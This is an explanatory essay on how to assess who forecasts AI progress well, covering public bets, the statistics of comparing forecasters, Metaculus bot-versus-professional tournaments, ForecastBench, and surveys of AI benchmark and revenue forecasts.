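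Bets on published company figures leave much less to judgement. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a 2025 bet between Remmelt and Marcus, at $5,000 against $25,000. Remmelt would win if two of three things happened by the end of 2026: OpenAI's annual revenue fell below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's fell below $400 million, or Nvidia's quarterly data centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion. The companies grew instead. According to later discussion of the bet, Anthropic took in $1.5 billion in the first weeks of 2026 alone, by one reader's low estimate, and Marcus asked for his money months before the deadline.

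The figures settled the bet clearly, but the bet was another stand-in for the actual disagreement. Remmelt expected a crash by 2029, and thought it would most likely reduce investment but leave revenue largely intact. He gave himself about a one-in-four chance of winning the $5,000 bet, and Marcus gave him 4%. The result is therefore log₂(0.96/0.75) = 0.36 bits of evidence in Marcus's favour. A crash would have been 2.6 bits of evidence in Remmelt's favour.

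Some bettors hand the decision to Metaculus. One sceptic offered a bet that would pay according to whether a Metaculus question on superintelligence had resolved by a given date. A reader objected that the terms favoured the sceptic. Superintelligence might arrive in 2027 and work quietly until people recognised it in 2030, by which time the sceptic would have won. Metaculus might also close, or reword the question. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving in time, an 80% chance of being recognised by the deadline if it does, and a 95% chance that the question survives unchanged. The chance of winning is

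0.60 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 46%

so a bet at even odds would lose money on average for someone who thinks superintelligence more likely than not. The sceptic offered to set a later date and to cancel the bet if the criteria changed. That deals with most of the objection, but a later date also delays the result.

Deadlines have favoured the status quo in bets on other subjects. Caplan won a bet with the commentator Mark Steyn because Britain was still in the European Union on 1 January 2020 (Caplan, *Steyn on Our EU Bet*). Britain was due to leave 30 days later.

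The table lists the main bets, including three that appear below.

| Bet | Who or what decides | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu's milestones | Written criteria | 2026 and 2030 | Both conceded in 2023 |
| AI market crash | Company revenue | End of 2026 | Marcus has claimed payment |
| Grilo and Colbourn | Survival of Colbourn or an heir | End of 2027 | Not due |
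| Gary Marcus and Brundage | Panel of judges | End of 2027 | Not due |
| Kulveit and the *AI 2027* team | Panel of people and AIs | April 2028 | Not due |
| Basch and the *AI 2027* team | Guillermo Rauch | End of 2028 | Not due |
| Caplan and Barnett's exams | Caplan, with an appeal | January 2029 | Not due |
| Caplan with Yudkowsky and with Colbourn | Any humans left on Earth | January 2030 | Not due |
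| Kokotajlo's AGI bet | Ramana Kumar | Mid-2030 | Not due |
| Explosive growth | Official GDP figures | End of 2033 | Not due |
| Caplan and Karnofsky | Caplan | End of 2044 | Not due |

### What a stake is good for

Bets make people commit to their forecasts in public. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of today's AI (not the Marcus of the market bet), had long listed things AI could not do. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet on ten of them between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if AI can't do at least eight by the end of 2027, and Marcus will give $2,000 if it can. Brundage has to be about 91% confident for the bet to make financial sense, and a commentator who didn't believe his own forecast would be unlikely to accept those terms.

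Barnett's loss was also useful because he published his mistakes one by one, which few people do after a vague prediction fails. He said the experience taught him that good bets on timelines are really hard to design.

Declining a bet is weak evidence that a forecaster doesn't believe their own forecast. One reader thought it telling that so few people with short timelines on LessWrong had accepted Barnett and Besiroglu's generous terms. Barnett replied that hardly anyone had realised how easy the benchmarks were. Another reader had noted that winning the 2030 bet would return only 33% over nearly eight years, less than an index fund might, and that money might not matter much by then.

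The size of a stake depends on the bettor's wealth as well as their confidence. In the growth bet, Ho put up $200,000 and Moll $40,000 at the same odds, but that doesn't mean Ho was five times as confident. Readers of Barnett and Besiroglu's offer disagreed about whether $1,000 was a serious sum, and one said that it would once have been nearly lifesaving for people they knew. The bettor's appetite for risk and other plans for the money also affect the stake. Remmelt called his bet a hedge, because he meant to spend any winnings on organising people against AI companies weakened by a crash.

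Bettors also choose their own questions, which leads to the adverse selection Christiano complained of after the olympiad, and they tend to choose the same question. The *AI 2027* team invited sceptics to bet against its scenario and soon confirmed two wagers. Diego Basch will pay $100 if AI reaches the scenario's superhuman coder stage by the end of 2028, and receive $100 if it doesn't. Jan Kulveit will pay $800 if *AI 2027* proves as accurate as Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, and receive $100 if it doesn't. Kokotajlo and colleagues received many more offers, but worried that most depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. Winning twenty of those bets would provide hardly any more evidence about who forecasts well than winning one.

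## How many predictions does it take to tell two forecasters apart?

The olympiad question could shift the odds between Yudkowsky and Christiano by a factor of two at most. A series of such questions could shift them much further, because bits of evidence from independent questions add up. Suppose one forecaster says 16% on every question and the other says 8%, as those two did about the olympiad.

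As with the olympiad, each event that happens is worth 1 bit to the first forecaster, and each one that doesn't is worth 0.1312 bits to the second. If 16% is the right figure, the first forecaster's average gain per question is

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.1312 = 0.0498 bits

If 8% is right, the second forecaster gains 0.0407 bits on average.

An onlooker who starts out trusting both forecasters equally needs log₂(20) = 4.32 bits of evidence to reach odds of 20 to 1. The average lead reaches this after 4.32/0.0498 = 87 questions if 16% is right, and after 4.32/0.0407 = 106 if 8% is right, but Yudkowsky and Christiano had only one question.

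If the 16% forecast is right, about 14 of the 87 events should happen. But there is a 16% chance that ten or fewer will, which would put the wrong forecaster ahead even after 87 questions. The right forecaster's lead reaches 20 to 1 only slightly more than half the time. For a 95% chance of reaching it, the two would need about 340 questions.

Bigger disagreements need far fewer. The table gives the number of independent questions after which the average lead reaches 20 to 1.

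| The two forecasts | If the lower one is right | If the higher one is right |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 149 | 149 |
| 8% and 16% | 106 | 87 |
| 20% and 40% | 33 | 29 |
| 20% and 50% | 16 | 13 |
| 10% and 50% | 8 | 6 |
| 10% and 90% | 2 | 2 |

The fourth row roughly matches the gap between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's probabilities that AI will outdo every human expert before 2029. About 15 independent disagreements of that size would probably give an onlooker good evidence of who forecasts better, but the two have found only a few questions on which both will give a number. For small gaps, the average evidence gained per question is about 0.72 × (gap)²/[p(1 − p)] bits, where p is the true probability, so halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed.

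All of this assumes that one forecaster is exactly right. If the true figure is 12%, the forecaster who says 16% gains only 0.0045 bits per question over the other, and it takes about 960 questions to tell them apart. But the two are then about equally good, so an onlooker loses little by not knowing which is better.

### A simulation with a perfect forecaster

Real forecasters give different probabilities for different questions. In Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, Nikos Bosse simulated this more realistic contest. He drew true probabilities at random between 0 and 1 and compared a perfect forecaster, who knew them, with others whose forecasts had random errors. He repeated the experiment a thousand times.

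In Bosse's contests with 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. With 50 questions, the forecaster with the largest errors still beat the perfect forecaster in about 8% of contests. A forecaster with half as much noise, whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, beat the perfect forecaster in about 24%. Bosse's questions were all independent, which questions in real contests often aren't, so a real contest of the same length provides weaker evidence of who is more skilled.

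A reader of Metaculus got similar numbers without a simulation. If every event has a 45% chance and one forecaster says 45% while the other says 55%, the worse forecaster looks better whenever more than half the events happen. That occurs 24% of the time with 51 questions and 8% of the time with 201. Another reader asked whether a difference too small to detect after 100 questions matters. Bosse thought an error of ten percentage points did. It depends on the decision, but the error could matter a lot to someone choosing between acting on one forecaster's 10% chance of catastrophe and another's 20%.

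### One fast year lifts every benchmark

Questions about AI are rarely independent. A better training method or a jump in spending can raise scores in mathematics, programming and games, as well as revenue, in the same year. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark, which is what we would expect if the errors had a common cause.

Suppose half of all years are fast for AI and half are slow. Each of 87 events has a 28% chance of happening in a fast year and a 4% chance in a slow one, so a forecaster who always says 16% is right on average. In a fast year, about 24 of the events happen, and the 16% forecaster finishes 16 bits ahead of one who always says 8%. In a slow year, three or four happen, and the 16% forecaster finishes 7.5 bits behind. Someone who treated the questions as independent would then wrongly favour the 8% forecaster at odds of about 180 to 1.

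Adding more questions about the same year makes this worse. With 870 questions, the better forecaster would finish about 75 bits behind in a slow year, and the onlooker would be almost certain that the other forecaster was better. Only questions about different years, or about things that don't depend on the pace of AI, would help.

### Weighting related questions

Metaculus deals with the problem by giving related questions less weight. Its example is a set of questions on whether each of 15 countries would confirm cases of a strain of mpox. If the disease spreads, many of the answers will be yes, and if it doesn't, most will be no. The set therefore provides more evidence of a forecaster's skill than one question would, but less than 15 unrelated ones.

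An independent question has a weight of 1. If organisers ask the same question again later, it gets a weight of ½ the second time, ⅓ the third time, and so on. For a group of N logically related questions, such as whether a quantity will exceed 0, 1 or 2, each question gets a weight of

log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1)

In a group of three, each question has a weight of log₂(4)/4 = 0.5, so the group counts as 1.5 questions. A group of six counts as 2.4, and a group of 64 counts as about six. A tournament with groups of six would need about 36 groups, or about 217 questions, to match 87 independent questions.

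The formula is a rule of thumb, and it would give a single question a weight of 0.5 instead of 1. Metaculus chose the weights by judgement for questions that are similar but not logically related, such as questions about the popularity of two rival candidates, and concedes that reasonable people could choose differently. The method also doesn't capture every link between questions. Someone could put questions about mathematics, programming and robots in three separate groups, even though one year of fast AI progress could decide them all.

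Weighting questions can change a ranking a lot. In September 2024, partway through its first tournament for forecasting programs, Metaculus ranked the bots with and without weights. One bot had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms, and it rose from 13th to 6th when those three counted as 1.5 questions. Another, which had answered more than 100 questions, fell from 18th to 36th. The choice of opponents and questions mattered even more for the bot that missed the K-pop award, which ranked 40th among the bots but first against the professionals. Metaculus attributed these swings mostly to noise.

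### Testing whether a lead is real

To judge whether a lead is more than luck, Metaculus uses a weighted t-test. For each question that both sides answered, it takes 100 times the natural logarithm of one side's probability for the actual outcome divided by the other's. It then calculates

t = weighted average score / (s/√W)

where s is the weighted standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how much they vary from question to question, and W is the sum of the weights. The denominator is the standard error, the typical amount by which luck moves the average. With around 100 questions, the 95% interval runs about two standard errors either side of the average. If the interval includes zero, the data don't show who is better.

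Replacing the number of questions with their total weight, W, makes the test more conservative. If 100 questions have a total weight of 50, the standard error is 1.41 times as large as it would be for 100 independent questions.

Metaculus chose the t-test after comparing it with bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws random samples from the actual scores to see how often the result changes. For the bot that finished first, ahead of the professionals, the t-test gave an interval of −14 to 28 and bootstrapping gave −8 to 20. Both intervals include zero, so the result didn't show that the bot was better than the professionals. For a bot with only five weighted questions, the t-test gave −115 to 130, while bootstrapping gave −4 to 10, which is far too precise for five questions.

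### Six rounds of professionals against bots

Metaculus has since run the comparison six times, each time with ten professional forecasters against a team of the best bots. In spring 2026, for example, the professionals had three days for each question, and the bots answered in the last 90 minutes without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Negative scores mean the bots did worse.

| Round | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
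|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The second round had 96 weighted questions, the fourth had 93 and the fifth had 99. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest result, with a p-value of 0.935. This means two equally good teams would finish at least 0.26 points apart about 94% of the time. The interval in the last row follows from that p-value.

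The professionals finished ahead in all six rounds, but their lead was clear in only three. The score of −8.9 in the second round was a large gap, about what a forecaster would get by randomly saying 30% or 70% about events that all have a 50% chance. But a reader of Metaculus skimmed the words "not with statistical significance" and took them to mean that bots were nearly as good as professionals.

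Adding up the bits makes the second round look far more decisive than the t-test does. The professionals' average lead of 8.9 points over 96 questions comes to 12 bits, or odds of more than 5,000 to 1, yet the p-value was 0.079. The odds compare two lists of probabilities for those particular events, assuming that one list is correct and the events are independent. The t-test assesses whether the professionals would keep their lead on new questions, and it allows for the possibility that a few extreme results produced that lead.

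Several results were extreme. The bot team that round was a single program, and it lost 197 points on one question about temperatures in Miami and Anchorage because it gave a 12% chance to something that happened. The professionals had given it 86%. The program gained 124 points on another question by giving Nvidia only a 3% chance of ending the year as the world's most valuable company. The professionals said 72%, and Nvidia didn't finish first. But the program had apparently reached 3% by using a value of $1.2 trillion for Nvidia when the company was worth $3.6 trillion. It still got full credit, because the scoring doesn't take into account how a forecast was reached.

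Between the fourth and fifth rounds, the gap shrank by almost 19 points, or about four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be luck. The further change from −1.25 to −0.26 could easily be luck (p = 0.784). In *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, Wilson (2026) warned against treating the spring result as a tie. The interval implies that a typical question moved the score up or down by about 18 points. If the professionals' true advantage is 1.25 points, Metaculus would need about 800 questions to detect it.

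The spring result also depends on which test is used. According to Metaculus, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If the two teams had been equally likely to win each question, the professionals would have won that many only about once in 200 tries. A test that counted wins would therefore have found the professionals clearly better, while the test of average scores did not. Metaculus had settled on average scores before the first round ended, so it couldn't have picked the test to suit the spring result.

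Fewer questions are sometimes enough. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*, by a Metaculus employee, compared the two platforms on 64 shared questions and found a significant difference, with Brier scores of 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold. But *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that the developers of another AI forecaster tested it against market prices, also on 64 questions, and said this was too few to separate the two. The number of questions needed depends on how much the forecasters differ.

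### The best of many may be lucky

A significance test for one forecaster is misleading if someone picked that forecaster for having the best score. Metaculus explains this with coins. A fair coin rarely lands heads five times in a row, so five heads is some evidence that a coin is biased. But if someone tosses 100 fair coins five times each, about three will land heads every time.

The summer 2026 tournament had 274 bots. If they had all been equally good, about seven would still have scored significantly above average by chance. Metaculus therefore chooses its bot team using questions the professionals don't answer, then makes a single comparison on the rest. It found the same problem when it looked for habits that successful bot makers shared. Four of 33 tests were significant individually, but none were after correcting for the number of tests.

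People who forecast AI don't have to pass a qualifying round. If 200 commentators each made ten predictions by tossing a coin, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of them got nine or more right. That person would probably become better known than the other 199, and anyone who then looked up the record would find it impressive. To correct for this, an onlooker would have to know how many people had been making predictions, or ignore the old predictions and test the person on new questions.

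Choosing the candidates in advance solves the problem only if the choice and the test use different data. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether any of 527 entries on ForecastBench, a leaderboard for AI forecasting systems, did better than the prediction-market prices they had been given. None did significantly better after a correction for 527 tests. Without the correction, two did: a system from the company Cassi AI and the median of a group of superforecasters. Dominus argued that these two deserved a separate test because other people had already singled them out. This is a weak argument for Cassi, because the leaderboard's organisers had singled it out for its high score on many of the same questions.

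### Questions that resolve early

Many questions about AI ask whether something will happen by a certain date. They can resolve yes as soon as it happens, but they can't resolve no until the date has passed. A record that includes every question resolved so far therefore favours whoever expects more to happen.

Metaculus imagines a ten-year tournament with 100 questions of this kind, each with a 20% chance of resolving yes. A perfect forecaster predicts 20% on every question, and an overoptimistic one predicts 50%. After a year, about two questions have resolved, both yes, and the optimist is 2.6 bits ahead. After nine years, 18 have resolved yes and the optimist leads by 24 bits. In the tenth year, two more questions resolve yes and the other 80 resolve no, and the perfect forecaster finishes 28 bits ahead.

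Judging the timelines dispute by milestones that AI has already reached favors people with short timelines, who will look good on those milestones even if they expected many others that haven't arrived. Metaculus avoids this bias in its comparisons by leaving out early results until the question's scheduled closing date.

### Forecasters who answered different questions

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, collected superforecasters' predictions only once, in July 2024. This makes them hard to compare with newer AI systems, which answer newer questions. According to Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, the institute has confirmed that the two sets of questions do not overlap.

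The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts forecasters' scores for the estimated difficulty of each question (*How well can large language models predict the future?*). For questions taken from prediction markets, it subtracts the market's own Brier score from the forecaster's. If a forecaster scores 0.08 on a question where the market scored 0.10, the adjusted score is −0.02. For questions generated from data, such as share prices, it uses a statistical model that estimates question difficulty and forecaster skill together.

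In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, and those for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute warned that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age.

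Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, had already objected in April. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* called the comparison extrapolated rather than head-to-head. It noted that four Google DeepMind systems had ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March, and that three had fallen below them by mid-April as more questions resolved. In July, its *Not So Fast* added that the human forecasts were two years old and came from people who worked largely alone and did little updating.

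Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, and its evidence was partly out of date. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board. Good Judgment also cited the large leads of Metaculus's professionals over bots, but the spring results published in September showed that those leads had mostly disappeared. Its main objection still holds, because the adjustment can't show how superforecasters would do on questions about 2026.

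The adjustment would be unfair if one side had answered more of the kinds of question on which the market is easier to beat. Dominus found that forecasters beat the market by more when its price is near 50%. But correcting for the mix of market questions that the superforecasters had answered changed their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, slightly in their favour.

The small number of human forecasts is a bigger problem. Only 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters answered have resolved, while some AI systems have answered thousands. Cassi's adjusted score is better than theirs by 0.0047, but the 95% interval for the superforecasters' score is 0.034 wide. To confirm a gap that small, the superforecasters would need more than 700 resolved market questions, even if luck had no effect on Cassi's score. With so few questions, a real advantage for either side could easily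 go unnoticed, so a p-value of 0.41 doesn't show that people and AI are equally good.

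## When everyone answers the same questions, does one camp do better?

Scores don't need adjusting for difficulty when all the forecasters answer the same questions at about the same time. AI Digest, which publishes explainers and a newsletter about AI, ran such a survey around the end of 2024, asking what AI would achieve in 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The analysis counts 421 participants, while the leaderboard ranks 413.

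Participants also said when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half expected it by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so the group had short timelines. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Most (73%) reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less.

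| Question for the end of 2025 | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software bugs | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard maths problems | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
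| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, except the one for Cybench. Revenue was nearly twice its median forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its median forecast.

Participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

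### Timelines of 2030 or earlier against later ones

Epoch AI divided the participants by their timelines and compared their scores on the five benchmarks. Higher scores are better, and those on the leaderboard run from about −6 to 2. Participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 averaged −0.014, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059. The second group's lead was very small and not statistically significant (p = 0.39). The p-value implies a 95% interval for that lead of roughly −0.09 to 0.24, so neither camp was far ahead.

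That interval is narrow because hundreds of people took part, but they all answered the same five questions about the same year. It is much better evidence of how the two groups compared in 2025 than of how they would compare in another year.

The survey also hardly tested how well people with long timelines forecast. If half the participants expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% by 2040, about four in five of the "later" group expected it in the 2030s. Someone who expected it to take until 2060 would have been unusual even in that group.

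In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland noted that the participants' median date for human-level AI was 2030 and that they were about right on benchmarks. He wrote that this would "naively" suggest the world is on track for human-level AI in 2030. The qualifier is needed because participants with later dates were also about right on benchmarks, so the same reasoning would suggest the world is on track for human-level AI after 2030.

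Some of the accuracy was also luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. These errors offset each other, so the combined forecast was almost exactly right.

### How the *AI 2027* team did

Three members of the AI Futures Project's staff appear on the leaderboard by name. Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo ranked 8th among the 138 people who answered before o3 came out.

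If ranks were random, three people would all finish in the top tenth only about once in a thousand tries. But these were the staff who agreed to share their names, and others may have done worse. If eight staff had taken part, for example, at least three would reach the top tenth by luck about 4% of the time. The ranks are still decent evidence that these three forecast well over one year.

They didn't do well just by expecting fast progress. Compared with other participants, they did best on Cybench, where progress was faster than the crowd expected, and on public concern, which grew more slowly than the crowd expected. All three did worst on benchmarks where they had expected too much progress, SWE-bench for Vollmer and RE-Bench for the other two. Participants with short timelines did no better as a group, so the team's success is evidence about its members, not about everyone who shares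 their views.

Lifland decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method, so he committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard. That kept him from advertising a result he had graded himself, but he still graded his colleagues' forecasts. Most of the answers were published numbers, which limited his discretion, though some required judgement. The RE-Bench result, for example, came from a model that attempted only five of the seven tasks, and stronger models might have scored higher. The organisers published their reasoning for each resolution, so anyone can check it.

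Cotra came third in the survey despite overestimating nearly every benchmark.

### Were people too sure of themselves?

Participants could also give an 80% interval for each answer, a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the benchmarks, the share of intervals that contained the result ranged from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench, but only 58% contained the true revenue. Across all seven questions the share was about 77%, close to the ideal 80%. However, most participants gave no valid intervals, and those who did may have thought harder about their uncertainty.

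An earlier exercise found much worse overconfidence. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) asked readers of his website for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question was what share of human participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. When Carlini (2025) looked at the answers, he found that no possible result fell inside more than half of the intervals, so at least half of them will be wrong whatever happens, when only a tenth should be.

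This is a clever test because it can reveal overconfidence years before the questions resolve, though it can't show who will be right. Carlini saw the same pattern across all his questions and thought it affected both people who expect AGI soon and people who think language models will never be useful, but he didn't publish separate figures for the two groups. Anyone could have avoided overconfidence by answering "0% to 100%". One reader came close, giving a range of $2 billion to $20 trillion for the value of the leading AI companies. Others were 90% sure that the most valuable company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion.

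Some readers seemed not to know what AI could already do. Their highest guess for 2027 was that AI would beat fewer than half the contestants, a level Carlini thought existing models could probably reach when he asked the question. A forecaster can make this mistake without any particular theory of how AI will develop.

### Superforecasters against AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk divided people by expertise instead of by timelines. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that superforecasters and domain experts assigned to four AI results. MATH and MMLU are the tests from Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, and QuALITY tests whether a model understands long texts. The last column gives the evidence in the experts' favour.

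| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Bits for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 |

The experts were closer on all four, but they too gave each result less than a 50% chance. Their olympiad forecast was almost the same as Christiano's 8%. Adding up the last column gives 6 bits, or odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. That would be strong evidence if the results were independent, but they aren't, because the same few years of progress in language models produced all four.

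Across all 38 resolved questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups performed about equally well. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly.

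The lack of correlation between accuracy and views on long-term risk is also based on the full set of questions, which covered energy, nuclear weapons and bioweapons as well as AI, so it doesn't show whether the people who were most accurate about AI are more worried about it or less. The institute plans to look again when more questions resolve in 2030.

### The forecasts that missed MATH

Forecasters had already badly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark before the tournament. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy under a proper scoring rule. The best MATH score was then 6.9%. The forecasters predicted it would reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%.

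In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for the following summer. The actual scores were 69.6% on MATH, slightly below his forecast, and 86.4% on MMLU, slightly above it. Both were well within his expected range. The Metaculus community's forecasts were slightly more accurate. So at least some forecasters had adjusted successfully one year after a huge miss.

Hypermind's forecasters did not adjust enough on MMLU. In July 2022 their median was 72.5%, and the true score fell far outside their range. Steinhardt said at the time that the median looked too low, because simply combining two existing models would give about 74%. One forecaster suggested that the website partly caused the error, recalling that an earlier version had limited how wide a range people could enter.

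Steinhardt also looked at the answers of the tournament's superforecasters. In the first round, they were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be no higher than 55%, apparently because they hadn't noticed that a new model had just reached 50%. They raised their forecasts in the final round. Part of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts in 2022 may therefore have arisen because the experts were following the news more closely. If so, that part of the gap gives little reason to prefer the experts' views about the 2040s.

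### What has resolved on the expert panel

Since mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly collected forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Many of the questions run to 2030 or 2040, but AI progress has already exceeded some of the shorter-range forecasts.

In a late 2025 survey, panelists predicted the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

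A reader pointed out that the test behind this seemingly enormous error had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved just one, but together they had solved three different problems. Solving five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The forecast was still too low, because the question asks for the best published score and a lucky score counts. But the jump in ability may have been much smaller than the jump in the score.

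In April and May 2026, panelists predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The median prediction was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR's highest measurement when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR announced a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

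In 2022, superforecasters expected less of AI than the experts did, but in 2026 this was not true on every question. The superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public said 2037.

### Todd's ranking

In October 2026, Todd used some of the same panel's forecasts to argue that almost everyone had underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. He thought superforecasters and the public had been furthest off, AI experts had done better but had still underestimated progress, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He placed *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

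Todd compared his own and other panelists' LEAP forecasts with the latest results. He also included *AI 2027*, statements by company leaders, his own 2025 essay and a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers. The researchers' median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. Todd compared that date with the solution OpenAI announced in September 2026. LEAP's experts had been somewhat closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040.

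Todd's forecasts were higher than most people's but still too low in mathematics and programming. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, and says AI reached 53% a year early. (That is eight of the test's 15 problems. The Forecasting Research Institute reported five for GPT-5.2.) His forecast that AI would manage six-hour tasks by the end of 2026 looked on track.

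He gave two reasons for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had put his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also hadn't appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 10% to 20% takes no longer than going from 2% to 4%.

Todd's conclusion about the direction of the errors is well supported for these questions, but the support for his ranking of the groups is much weaker. He didn't calculate a score for each group, and company leaders hadn't answered the same questions as the panel. He also judged the leaders by a looser standard, writing that a reader would have done well to assume that whatever they said would happen in six months would take six to 18. Taking 18 months instead of six means moving at a third of the predicted pace, slower than the 65% that the AI Futures Project first estimated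 for its own scenario.

The forecasts also date from different times. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* predicted $38 billion for the leading company in September, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The superforecasters came closer, but they had more recent revenue figures, because *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, before the panel's first survey.

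Todd was also more bullish than most of the people he graded, and he chose which forecasts to discuss, so the conclusion that bullish forecasters were nearer the truth suits him. But he published his own worst misses and said that his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for all the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 might have been too optimistic. He also reported that he and most other forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

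A different selection of predictions gives the opposite result. *2025 in AI predictions* reviews notable public predictions about 2025, made between 2023 and 2025, and finds that most overestimated AI. Its author suspects a selection effect, since people who expect something impressive soon are more likely to make a notable prediction about it. Panels avoid this effect because the organisers choose the questions, and even panelists who expect nothing unusual have to answer. The review's finding is compatible with the surveys about 2026, in which respondents mostly expected too little.

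### Does missing a benchmark mean missing AGI?

Some people have long timelines because they expect benchmark scores to rise slowly. Others, including Erdil, may expect scores to rise quickly but doubt that high scores mean AI is close to replacing workers. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Erdil and Lifland, and it could help explain why the two camps in the AI Digest survey scored so similarly.

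Suppose an onlooker gives equal weight to three views: AGI is near, AGI is far off because AI is improving slowly, and AGI is far off because benchmarks are a poor guide to useful work. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that fast benchmark progress has an 80% chance under the first and third views and a 20% chance under the second. After seeing fast progress, the onlooker should give the three views about 44%, 11% and 44%.

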